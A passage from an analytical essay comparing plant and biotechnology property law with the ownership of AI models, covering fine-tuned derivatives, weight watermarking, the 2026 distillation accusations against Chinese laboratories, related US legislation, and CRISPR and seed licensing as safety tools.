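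Courts have not necessarily followed. Dreyfus' *Is Tang Gold an essentially derived variety of Nadorcott?* (2026) describes a dispute over Tang Gold, a variety that breeders derived by irradiation. The owner of the rights to Nadorcott, a mandarin created in Morocco, sued the British supermarket chain Asda for selling Tang Gold. In March 2026 the High Court judge Mellor dismissed the claim in *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor*. Fruitnet's *UK judge's decision to dismiss Nador Cott Protection's case* reports that he held that Tang Gold was not essentially derived from Nadorcott.

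This was the first substantive British ruling on the subject, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Sowing the seeds*, and there have been few elsewhere. AIPH's *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)* says contradictory national decisions have made such cases too risky to bring. After more than 30 years, breeders have a fairly clear way to measure genetic similarity but still cannot reliably predict who will win in court.

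### Three kinds of model offspring

People who fine-tune an open-weight model often leave its weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. In the most common method, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to an original matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has rank 8, which means that B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The original matrix contains:

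4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.

The adapter contains:

(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39 per cent as many.

The developer can distribute the adapter alone, for users to combine with their own copy of the base model, or merge the two first and distribute the resulting matrix W′. Merging changes almost all of the 16.8 million numbers, usually by a little. Someone else might compress the base model by rounding each number to fewer digits, which needs no new training.

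| | Adapter alone | Merged model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the file contains | New numbers only | The base weights, slightly changed | The base weights, rounded |
| If a patent covered the base weights | The file may not infringe, but running it with the base model uses the patented weights | Making or using it would probably need permission | Making or using it would probably need permission |
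| Under a rule like the breeders' | Unclear, because plants have no close equivalent | Anyone could make it, but selling it would need consent | It would probably count as the original |
| Under present law | Its maker can keep it secret or license it | Depends mainly on the base model's licence | Depends mainly on the base model's licence |

Ownership of the adapter is the easiest of the three to assign. Whoever trained it has the best claim to it, because it contains none of the base developer's weights. But the adapter is useless without the base model, so a base developer with a patent could sue people who run the two together. In the United States, the developer could sometimes also sue the adapter's supplier for knowingly helping them infringe.

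A merged model resembles Schmeiser's canola, in which the patented part ran through the whole plant. Under the majority's reasoning, the company that fine-tuned the model could own the resulting file and still need permission to use the base weights inside it. Under *Bowman*, copying the merged model onto a thousand servers would be more like planting a bean than reselling one. But a developer that posts weights for download has normally permitted some copying. If it posted them without a licence, users could argue, as Kagan suggested for farmers, that the release implied permission for ordinary use.

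The Canadian method of calculating profits would often leave the base developer with little. If a company earns $1 million from a product built on one model and would have earned $950,000 using the best free alternative, it would owe only the $50,000 difference. If several open-weight models are about equally good, the difference could be close to zero.

These results assume a patent on the base weights, which a developer almost certainly could not get. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. Someone who receives a merged model from a third party may therefore have infringed no established right, and may have made no promise to the base developer either.

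If lawmakers wanted to give base developers some rights over fine-tuned models, the breeders' rule would work better than either seed ruling. It would allow anyone to experiment and require consent only for commercial release. It would also stop rights from accumulating. If ten companies fine-tuned a model in turn, the last would need consent from the original developer but not from the nine in between, provided that every version was essentially derived from the first.

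An equal average of two unrelated models would probably fall outside the rule, as an ordinary cross between two plants does, because neither parent predominates. A mixture of 98 per cent one model and 2 per cent another would be closer to repeated backcrossing.

Lawmakers would also face the breeders' dispute over essential characteristics. A company might turn a general model into an excellent programming model while changing its weights only slightly. The company could argue under the narrow reading that it had changed the feature customers pay for, but under the broad reading the new skill would count as just a difference caused by fine-tuning. The breeders' test also leaves out how much the second developer spent, which would be hard to defend if the fine-tuning had cost more than the original training.

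### What licences ask of people who build on a model

Open-weight licences mostly require later developers to give credit and include notices, and do not give the original developer ownership of what later developers make. Meta's licence for Llama 4 explicitly provides that, as between Meta and a person who modifies the model, that person owns the modifications, subject to Meta's rights in the original. Anyone who distributes a modified version must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama to train or improve another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

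Under UPOV's 2023 notes, by contrast, a derived plant variety should have a different name from the initial variety, so that buyers can tell the two apart. Meta's naming rule makes a model's origin visible, but it also means that the name of every derivative advertises Meta.

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek has used for many of its models, requires much less. A developer must keep the copyright and permission notice in all copies or substantial portions of the original. A merged model plausibly contains a substantial portion of the base weights, but an adapter does not. The Apache 2.0 licence also requires developers to mark the files they change, and lets them license their own modifications on different terms. Neither licence requires a derivative to carry the original model's name.

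The Chinese company Moonshot added a condition to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 models. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. The condition doesn't affect small developers, and the largest ones give Moonshot publicity instead of money.

In 2026, two companies drew public criticism over how they had credited the models they built on. Cursor, which makes software for writing code, had built a model on Kimi, and the Japanese company Rakuten had built one on a DeepSeek model. Neither dispute was about whether the company could build on the weights. Breeders' rights would have given the original developers a say in the sale of the new models, whereas developers who use a permissive licence give that up in advance.

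### Proving that one model comes from another

A patented gene is fairly easy to detect. Monsanto could test a canola plant for the gene, or spray the plant with Roundup and see whether it survived. Comparing two sets of weights can give even stronger evidence, if the investigator has both files.

One common measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists of numbers are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight by about 1 per cent of its size, in directions unrelated to the original values. The similarity between the old and new matrices is then:

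1 ÷ √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995.

If two matrices of this size came from separate training runs and their numbers were effectively random, the typical similarity would be only about:

1 ÷ √16,777,216 = 1 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.0002.

Real weights are not perfectly random, but the gap between related and unrelated models is so wide that even a heavily fine-tuned model should be clearly traceable to its original. Plant breeders can rarely separate the two so easily, because lettuces from separate breeding programmes can share most of their genetic markers. The choice of measure still matters, since a test that counted unchanged numbers would find almost none in the merged model, which might then be wrongly classed as new.

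If someone has reordered a model's units to hide its origin, an investigator has to match them to the original model's units before comparing the weights. Developers can also prepare for a dispute by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern they can later reveal.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes the basic method of watermarking a model's weights. The owner chooses a sequence of ones and zeros and a secret key, which is a table of random numbers. Training then adjusts some of the weights slightly so that combining them with the key produces the sequence. But a thief can search for a different key that produces a sequence of the thief's choosing, without changing the weights. Both sides would then appear to have a valid watermark.

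Yao and colleagues prevent this by calculating the sequence from the key with a hash function, whose output changes unpredictably with any change to the input. Each time the thief adjusts the key to fit the sequence, the required sequence changes. The sequence also determines which weights carry the watermark, so a thief who adds a second watermark will mostly alter different weights. In their example with 16 weights, the owner and the thief each select eight after one round, with four in common. After a second round, each has four, with none in common.

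A watermark test has to tolerate some errors, because fine-tuning may flip a few of the ones and zeros. This raises the risk of a false match. An unrelated model would match all 32 digits of a random sequence about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the test allows up to four errors, 41,449 different sequences pass, and the chance rises to:

41,449 ÷ 2³² ≈ 1 in 104,000.

That risk is still small if an owner tests one suspected model, but it matters more if the owner tests every model on a public website. A longer sequence would reduce the risk.

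Yao and colleagues tested their method on 13 architectures, with five image classification tasks and one text generation task, and reported that the watermark withstood fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of the weights. They assumed that the thief had limited computing power, since one with more could train a new model. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) also found that its watermark remained detectable after fine-tuning, but used only two standard sets of small images. Neither result is much evidence of whether a watermark would survive in a large language model that another company has retrained for weeks.

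The error rates of different methods are also hard to compare. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image and video models, lists standardised testing and resistance to determined attackers among the unsolved problems. Seed breeders, by contrast, have agreed on thresholds for some crops.

All of these comparisons require the suspect model's weights. If a company offers its model only through a website, an outsider can ask specially chosen questions and look for unusual answers that the original developer may have trained the model to give. Sangeeth and colleagues describe such tests as generally less robust than tests on the weights. A watermark in the base model cannot identify a separately distributed adapter, although the adapter's dimensions may indicate which base model it fits.

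A lawsuit can solve the problem of access. Some of the samples from Schmeiser's fields were taken under a court order, and a judge could similarly order a company to let an independent expert compare its weights with the base model's. The base developer would first need enough evidence to justify the order. A rule like the breeders' could help by requiring a company to produce its training records once its model's answers raised a strong suspicion that it was derived from the base model.

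## Is a model trained on another model's outputs a copy?

A model trained on another model's outputs is usually not a copy in law. It has its own weights, and copyright almost certainly doesn't cover the answers it learned from. The original model's developer has better claims when a rival obtained those answers through fake accounts or by evading a ban, because these claims depend on how the rival got access, not on what it built. American companies and agencies have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale.

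### What the student takes from the teacher

In distillation, the student model learns to predict the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher's answer continues with a particular word, and the student gives that word a probability of q. A common measure of the student's error is −ln q:

- if q is 0.2, the error is about 1.61;
- if q is 0.8, the error is about 0.22.

Training adjusts the student model's weights to reduce the difference between its answers and the teacher model's over many examples. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights than the teacher. Comparing weight files is a reliable way to identify a fine-tuned model, but it would normally show no relationship between a student and its teacher. The student resembles the teacher only in what it does, like new code written to imitate an existing program, which copyright generally allows.

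### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on answers from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

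The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its ban on this kind of training.

Anthropic's post includes no reply from the laboratories, and outsiders cannot check the company's account records. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a way for the United States to extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy. This objection to the US government's motives could be right even if Anthropic's figures are accurate.

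Distillation is also common among American companies. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method and notes that leading laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to IIPLA, an intellectual property law association, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

### How much does distillation contribute?

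American officials believe that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. In a joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a joint November report with the House committee on China.

Other analysts are less sure how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, noted after the first accusations that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to settle that question before restricting models further. An August article in War on the Rocks argued that ending the distillation campaigns would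 slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and described Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of agents as homegrown.

The number of exchanges doesn't settle the matter. Suppose each exchange supplied 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and that a laboratory pre-trains its model on 15 trillion tokens. The exchanges Anthropic counted would then amount to:

16,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data.

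But a laboratory would probably use the teacher's answers for fine-tuning, where even 1,000 good examples can have a large effect. The most direct test of that effect would be to train the same student model with and without the answers and compare the results, but only the accused laboratories have the data and models to do that.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright is the weakest of the developer's possible claims. Henderson and Lemley conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that developers do not own their models' outputs, because no human wrote them. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign to customers whatever rights they may have in the outputs. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so a laboratory that broke them might not receive those rights, if any exist.

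A trade secret claim is stronger, but a distiller never obtains the secret weights. The distiller studies answers that the developer sends voluntarily, and trade secret law allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully.

The most helpful precedent for developers is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could get individual quotes from Compulife's website, but a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because a program can collect far more quotes than any person could.

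The federal trade secrets statute lists misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and using a fake account to evade a regional ban fits that description. But Compulife's competitor ended up with a large part of the secret database, whereas a distiller ends up with different weights that give similar answers. The developer would therefore have to persuade a court that the model's behaviour as a whole is a secret, even though the developer sells that behaviour to the public. The developer would have a better case if the rival had extracted something hidden from every customer, such as the model's full reasoning.

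The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a licence-plate database for a forbidden private purpose. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. Henderson and Lemley infer that a customer who merely breaks a developer's terms doesn't violate the Act either.

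The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems to cover a company that returns under false names after a model's developer has banned it, but not an ordinary customer who trains a new model on that model's answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses.

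### Can the terms of use forbid it?

Most developers of closed models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Henderson and Lemley argue that these terms are much weaker than they look because they aren't backed by a property right. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts for such breaches but had never sued for money or a court order.

Contracts are easy to form. Courts usually enforce terms that a customer has clicked to accept, and often terms that a sign-in page displays clearly. The harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims arise under state law, so preemption can apply to them, even when the material has no copyright protection. Otherwise companies could use contracts to regain control over facts and ideas that Congress had left free.

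Federal appeals courts disagree about how far this rule reaches. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the website Genius accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, whose copyright belonged to others. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation nearly the same, since model developers also want to control the reuse of text they don't own.

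They also rely on *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a California trial judge, William Alsup, stopped the social network X from using its terms of service against a company that collected and sold public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

Even a valid contract would not bind third parties. If a customer posts a million answers online, another company can train on them without having agreed to any terms. The developer may also struggle to prove its loss, or to collect damages from a laboratory with no assets in the United States.

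The best reply is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent heavily on compiling telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect, and sold them cheaply to people who agreed not to use them commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for paying users. Judge Frank Easterbrook upheld the restriction because a contract binds only the parties, whereas copyright restricts everyone. Several other appeals courts have followed him. Celera's sales of gene data also relied on the idea that a company can sell access to information it doesn't own and attach conditions.

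Alsup's ruling also leaves room for this reply. He said his concern was standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. A large AI company that opens a business account knows what it is agreeing to. It also uses the developer's computers to get every answer, while Bright Data collected posts that were already public.

The reply is persuasive in the case of a rival laboratory that accepted the terms itself, at least outside the Second Circuit, but not in the case of someone who found the answers online. It also doesn't answer the objection that a ban on competing models restrains competition, which courts may refuse to support. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), for example, a software company lost its copyright claim because its standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years.

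Developers have their own reasons not to test in court whether terms that forbid training are fully enforceable. Many of them trained on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, so a ruling in favor of full enforcement could hurt them more than it helped.

### How Washington responded

In a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security reports that the administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese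 company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would require the government to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks", publish a list of them, and consider restricting American exports to them. It would also let the president freeze their assets in the United States.

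The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the extractor also does any one of the following:

- evades access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model.

Any one of these is enough, so a customer who uses a real name and breaks the terms falls into the same category as a company with thousands of fake accounts. The bill also reaches beyond China and Russia. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so it could cover a university laboratory in Toronto. Training that complies with the developer's terms is exempt, so in practice each developer decides what counts as an attack.

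Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* supports the bill but raises a similar objection. Terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so she would narrow the bill's definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She would also explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. The narrower definition would still cover the conduct Anthropic described, so Congress would give up little by adopting it.

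The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Huizenga's bill had apparently not become law by November 15, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged the federal government to pass it.

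A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That definition could matter more than the guidance, because courts and other agencies might adopt it.

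### Is the American position inconsistent?

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told a New York court hearing the copyright litigation against OpenAI that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use, and that a contrary ruling would help foreign rivals. The filing appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the training cases, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Eight days later, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs.

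Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington's position is inconsistent. The department says that the copyright authors usually own in their books doesn't entitle them to stop a company from training on the text. Yet developers want to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, even though they probably have no copyright in those answers.

The usual answer is that the fraud is what's wrong. The War on the Rocks article distinguishes distillation as a training method from a scheme to access a competitor's product by deception. The two government positions also don't formally conflict, because fair use is a defence to a copyright claim and doesn't excuse lying to get the material. As the copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out, the department's statement also covered only copying at the training stage.

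The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* made a similar distinction between lawfully acquired books and pirated ones. Under the same principle, a laboratory could train on answers it had obtained honestly but would be penalised if it had used fake accounts to get them.

But that principle doesn't justify everything developers want. Their terms also forbid a rival from training on their models' outputs even if it pays full price under its own name, and H.R. 8283 would treat such a rival as an attacker if it is foreign. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair against a ban on distillation itself, but not against a ban on gaining access by fraud.

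### Secret corn or biological medicines?

Biotechnology law offers two ways to protect an investment against a rival that builds something similar but not identical. One is the trade secret rule in *Pioneer Hi-Bred v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (1994), which concerned Pioneer's secret parent lines of hybrid corn. Holden sold parent lines to Pioneer's competitors. Laboratory tests and side-by-side plantings indicated that several of Holden's lines descended from Pioneer's, and the trial court did not accept Holden's account of their origin.

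Holden's corn lines were not identical to Pioneer's, but the appeals court upheld the finding of misappropriation because Holden had bred them from improperly obtained seed. Developers would like a similar rule for distilled models, since it would cover models derived from theirs as well as exact copies.

But Holden had used Pioneer's living material, including the genes Pioneer kept secret. A distiller is more like a breeder who buys the hybrid seed, studies how it grows, and develops an unrelated line that performs as well. Trade secret law allows that if the breeder bought the seed honestly. *Pioneer* is therefore a good precedent against someone who steals weights and fine-tunes them, but a poor one against most distillers.

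The other approach comes from biological medicines, which companies make in or from living cells. A rival cannot reproduce such a medicine exactly, partly because the original maker keeps its cells and process secret. In 2010 Congress created a shorter route to approval for products highly similar to an approved medicine. A rival may rely on the regulator's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective, so it needs much less evidence of its own.

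In return, the original maker gets a fixed period of exclusivity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not accept a rival's application under the shorter approval route until four years after it first licenses the original, or approve one until 12 years after. This exclusivity doesn't depend on a patent, and a rival can still run a full set of trials and seek approval independently. Minor changes to the original, such as a new dosing schedule, don't start a new period.

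| | *Pioneer v. Holden* | Biological medicines |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival may not do | Obtain a secret improperly and build on it | Rely on the original maker's evidence too early |
| How long protection lasts | Until the secret becomes public | 12 years from the first licence |
| Who enforces it | The owner, by suing | The FDA, by withholding approval |
| What a similar rule would cover in distillation | Access by deception to something secret | Any competing product trained on the model's answers during the period |

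The rule for medicines fits distillation better. It addresses the developer's complaint that a rival saves money by relying on the developer's expensive work. A court wouldn't have to decide that the student is a copy or that publicly available answers are secret. A rival that trains its model without the teacher's answers remains free to compete.

Twelve years would be far too long, though, because a model that lost half its value each year would have only about 0.02 per cent of it left at the end.

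The Federal Trade Commission argued in 2009 that 12 to 14 years of exclusivity was unnecessary even for medicines. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, puts the American industry's lead at six to 12 months. On that estimate, about one year of exclusivity from a model's release would protect most of the lead.

Enforcement would be harder than for medicines. A drug company needs the FDA's approval and has to name the product it relies on. A developer can release a model without disclosing how it was trained, so a regulator would need access to training records. The regulator could do little about a laboratory abroad except restrict its sales in the United States, which would not do much to stop people from downloading open weights.

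How much a rule restricting distillation would hinder research depends on whom it exempts. Scientists distil models to study them cheaply, and Henderson and Lemley warn that existing terms of use discourage research done in good faith. A rule limited to commercial products would not affect this work. But if a university published the weights of a distilled model, any company could build a product on them. Congress would have to restrict what the university could publish or accept that companies could avoid the rule this way. Developers would also need protection from liability for model-written text they collected from the web without knowing its source.

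A ban on fraudulent access would hinder research much less, because honest researchers rarely need thousands of false identities. It would also cover the campaigns that Anthropic described. Congress would have a reason to add a fixed period of exclusivity only if distillation by honest customers turned out to discourage investment in new models, and the accusations made in 2026 mostly don't concern that kind of distillation.

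## Did ownership make biotechnology safer?

Ownership did little to make biotechnology safer. Scientists, research funders and regulators wrote the main safety rules, which applied regardless of who held the patent. Some patent owners later used their licences to forbid uses they considered harmful, but these bans had large gaps. Seed companies' contracts kept independent scientists from testing the companies' products. Developers of closed AI models have more practical control than a patent ever gave its owner, but only over their own models and only while they keep the weights secure.

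### Why the Court would not weigh the hazards

The patent office opposed Chakrabarty's patent by citing old statutes and by warning the justices about genetic engineering itself. An outside group, the Peoples Business Commission, supported the warning. Their briefs quoted scientists, including Nobel laureates, who feared that the research would spread disease and pollution, reduce genetic diversity or devalue human life.

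Burger called these hazards a "gruesome parade of horribles", though he conceded that people sometimes seem unable to control the forces they create. The U.S. Supreme Court then declined to consider the hazards. Burger wrote that refusing patents would not end the research, because scientists had already done a great deal of it without knowing whether they could patent the results. A ruling might speed the work up or slow it down, "but that is all". He also thought judges were not competent to decide whether the fears were justified, because that required the kind of investigation that legislatures, not courts, can carry out.

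Burger's point about speed is weaker than he made it sound, because a slower industry is safer if regulators need years to write good rules. But withholding patents would have been a crude way to slow it. It would have removed the reward for harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, and it would not have slowed people who need no reward. His point about competence is harder to answer. In a footnote, he added that the other branches had already acted, citing the safety guidelines for genetic research that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued in 1976 and relaxed in 1978.

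### Rules that applied whoever held the patent

Those guidelines began with scientists. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, the inventors of gene splicing, both signed the request more than six years before their universities' first patent on the method issued.

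About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and the NIH built its guidelines on the same idea. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories, and often weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. For some experiments, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive an escape. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so a one-litre spill could still leave:

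1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000 survivors.

That is why the guidelines required physical barriers too.

The NIH could enforce its safety rules only by withdrawing research money, so the rules did not bind private companies. Patents helped a little with this problem. In 1978 the NIH allowed universities to keep licensing gene-splicing inventions made with its grants, provided that the licensed companies followed its containment standards. Patent licences thus extended the standards to companies that the NIH could not regulate directly, but a public agency had written the standards and insisted on them.

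In 1986, the White House divided the regulation of biotechnology products among existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration took medicines and most food, the Department of Agriculture took plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and many microbes. That year the EPA fined a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, for injecting altered bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission for an outdoor test. A patent would have been no defence, because it gives its owner only the right to exclude others from using the invention. For example, General Electric's 1981 patent on Chakrabarty's bacterium gave the company no right to pour the bacteria onto an oil spill.

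### Can a licence forbid dangerous uses?

The best-known attempt by an owner to act as a private regulator involves CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a place chosen by a short guide molecule. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important CRISPR patents. In 2016 it licensed them to Monsanto for use in crops, with restrictions that it planned to include in later agricultural licences. The institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* forbids licensees to make gene drives or sterile seeds. It also restricts work on tobacco, but allows research on the plant and its use to manufacture medical proteins.

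The ban on sterile seeds was meant to protect farmers, who would otherwise have to buy new seed every year. The ban on gene drives was meant to protect ecosystems. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half its offspring. A CRISPR gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. Scientific American reported that such a gene could spread through an entire population in a few generations.

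A simple model shows how. Suppose that animals mate at random, the drive always copies itself, and it doesn't affect survival. An animal then passes on a drive-free chromosome only if it inherited one from both parents. If 99 per cent of chromosomes are drive-free at the start, the drive-free share after eight generations is:

0.99^(2⁸) = 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.076, or about 8 per cent.

The drive has spread from 1 per cent to about 92 per cent of chromosomes. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1 per cent. Most real drives would spread less smoothly, but a small release could still be very hard to reverse.

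The Broad Institute's medical licences have limits too. Its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* rules out human germline editing. According to BioEdge, its licence to the company Editas Medicine also forbade modifying animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

These bans can spread when owners combine their patents. The seed company Pioneer controlled other CRISPR rights that crop developers needed, and it agreed to license them jointly with the institute. Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* says the joint licence keeps the same prohibitions, so a company that needs both sets of patents cannot avoid the prohibitions by going to Pioneer. Rival patents can weaken the bans, because a company that can manage with either owner's patents can choose the owner that imposes fewer restrictions. Corporate Knights' *new genes*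 notes that researchers from Berkeley and Vienna also claimed CRISPR.

### Patenting a gene drive to restrain it

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014, suggested using patents to restrain work on them. The owner could refuse a licence to anyone who would not publish their plans before starting work. This proposal is more ambitious than the Broad Institute's ban because it is meant to govern the whole field, including people who had never wanted a licence.

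In the United States, a patent on a gene drive could be enforced against universities, because *Madey v. Duke* left them almost no exemption for research. That ruling hinders ordinary scientists, but it would help a patent owner who wanted to restrain them. Most European countries let scientists experiment on a patented invention, so an owner there probably could not stop a laboratory from studying or improving a gene drive.

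A patent also applies only where it was granted, but mosquitoes can cross borders. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, the kind of use the Broad Institute's licences forbid. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally, in a prosecution that did not depend on anyone's patent.

Another problem is that the institute's CRISPR patents are temporary. It began applying for them in late 2012, so they will start to expire in the early 2030s. An edited human gene or a gene drive could last for many generations after that.

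Even while a patent lasts, its owner must detect a forbidden use and then sue. A small edit in a crop may look just like a natural mutation. A gene drive is easier to recognise because it carries the CRISPR machinery with it, but by the time anyone caught a sample in the wild, the drive would already have been released. Winning the case might not stop the use. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2006, American judges have weighed the public interest before ordering an infringer to stop, and they might let a government agency continue with a drive against malaria.

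Owners also choose which uses to forbid, and they can change their minds or sell the patent. Monsanto had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so it probably gave up little by accepting the ban in 2016. It would have been a better test if the institute had given up a profitable market. The people most likely to build a gene drive may not have needed a commercial licence, since the institute and Pioneer make their patents freely available to academic and non-profit researchers.

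The scholars who urged other inventors to copy the institute accepted some of this. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, they said they did not mean that licensing bans should replace policymaking. That seems right. A licence ban is easy to write and may discourage a respectable company, but it cannot be the main safeguard against an irreversible release.

Patenting a hazardous invention also means publishing instructions for making it. Congress has dealt with the most extreme cases by barring patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, and by letting the government order an applicant to keep an invention secret when publication would harm national security. Both safety measures work by suspending the usual exchange of public disclosure for exclusive rights.

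### Refusing a patent is not a ban

Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn, held a German patent on immature nerve cells made from human embryonic stem cells. He hoped to use them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent under Directive 98/44/EC, which bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos.

In *Brüstle v. Greenpeace* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that rule broadly, holding that an invention is unpatentable if it requires destroying embryos, even if someone destroyed them long before and the patent claims never mention them. The court also held that applying for a patent on research with embryos counts as a commercial use.

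The ruling did not prohibit the research. The court pointed out that the Directive deals with patents and does not regulate experiments on embryos. German law continued to allow some work with imported stem cells, and Britain continued to license scientists to derive new ones. Investors had less reason to fund the research, but where it was legal, a laboratory could now use the unpatentable methods without paying Brüstle. In 2012 Germany's highest civil court upheld a narrower version of his patent, limited to cells obtained without destroying embryos.

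Refusing to grant property rights in a dangerous AI model would have even less effect than the refusal in Brüstle's case, because a developer that keeps its weights secret does not need a patent to make money from them.

### Seed contracts and independent tests

Seed contracts can serve safety. Some engineered corn produces its own insecticide, and insects become resistant to it if they feed on no other corn. The EPA therefore required companies to have farmers plant part of their land with ordinary corn, where susceptible insects could survive and breed. The companies wrote this requirement into the contracts farmers signed when they bought seed.

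The same contracts typically barred research on the seed without the company's permission. In February 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists complained to the EPA that these restrictions prevented independent work on important questions and limited the evidence that reached the agency's expert panels. They withheld their names because they depended on the companies' cooperation. A scientist who avoided the contract by getting seed from a neighbour would still infringe the patent by growing it without permission.

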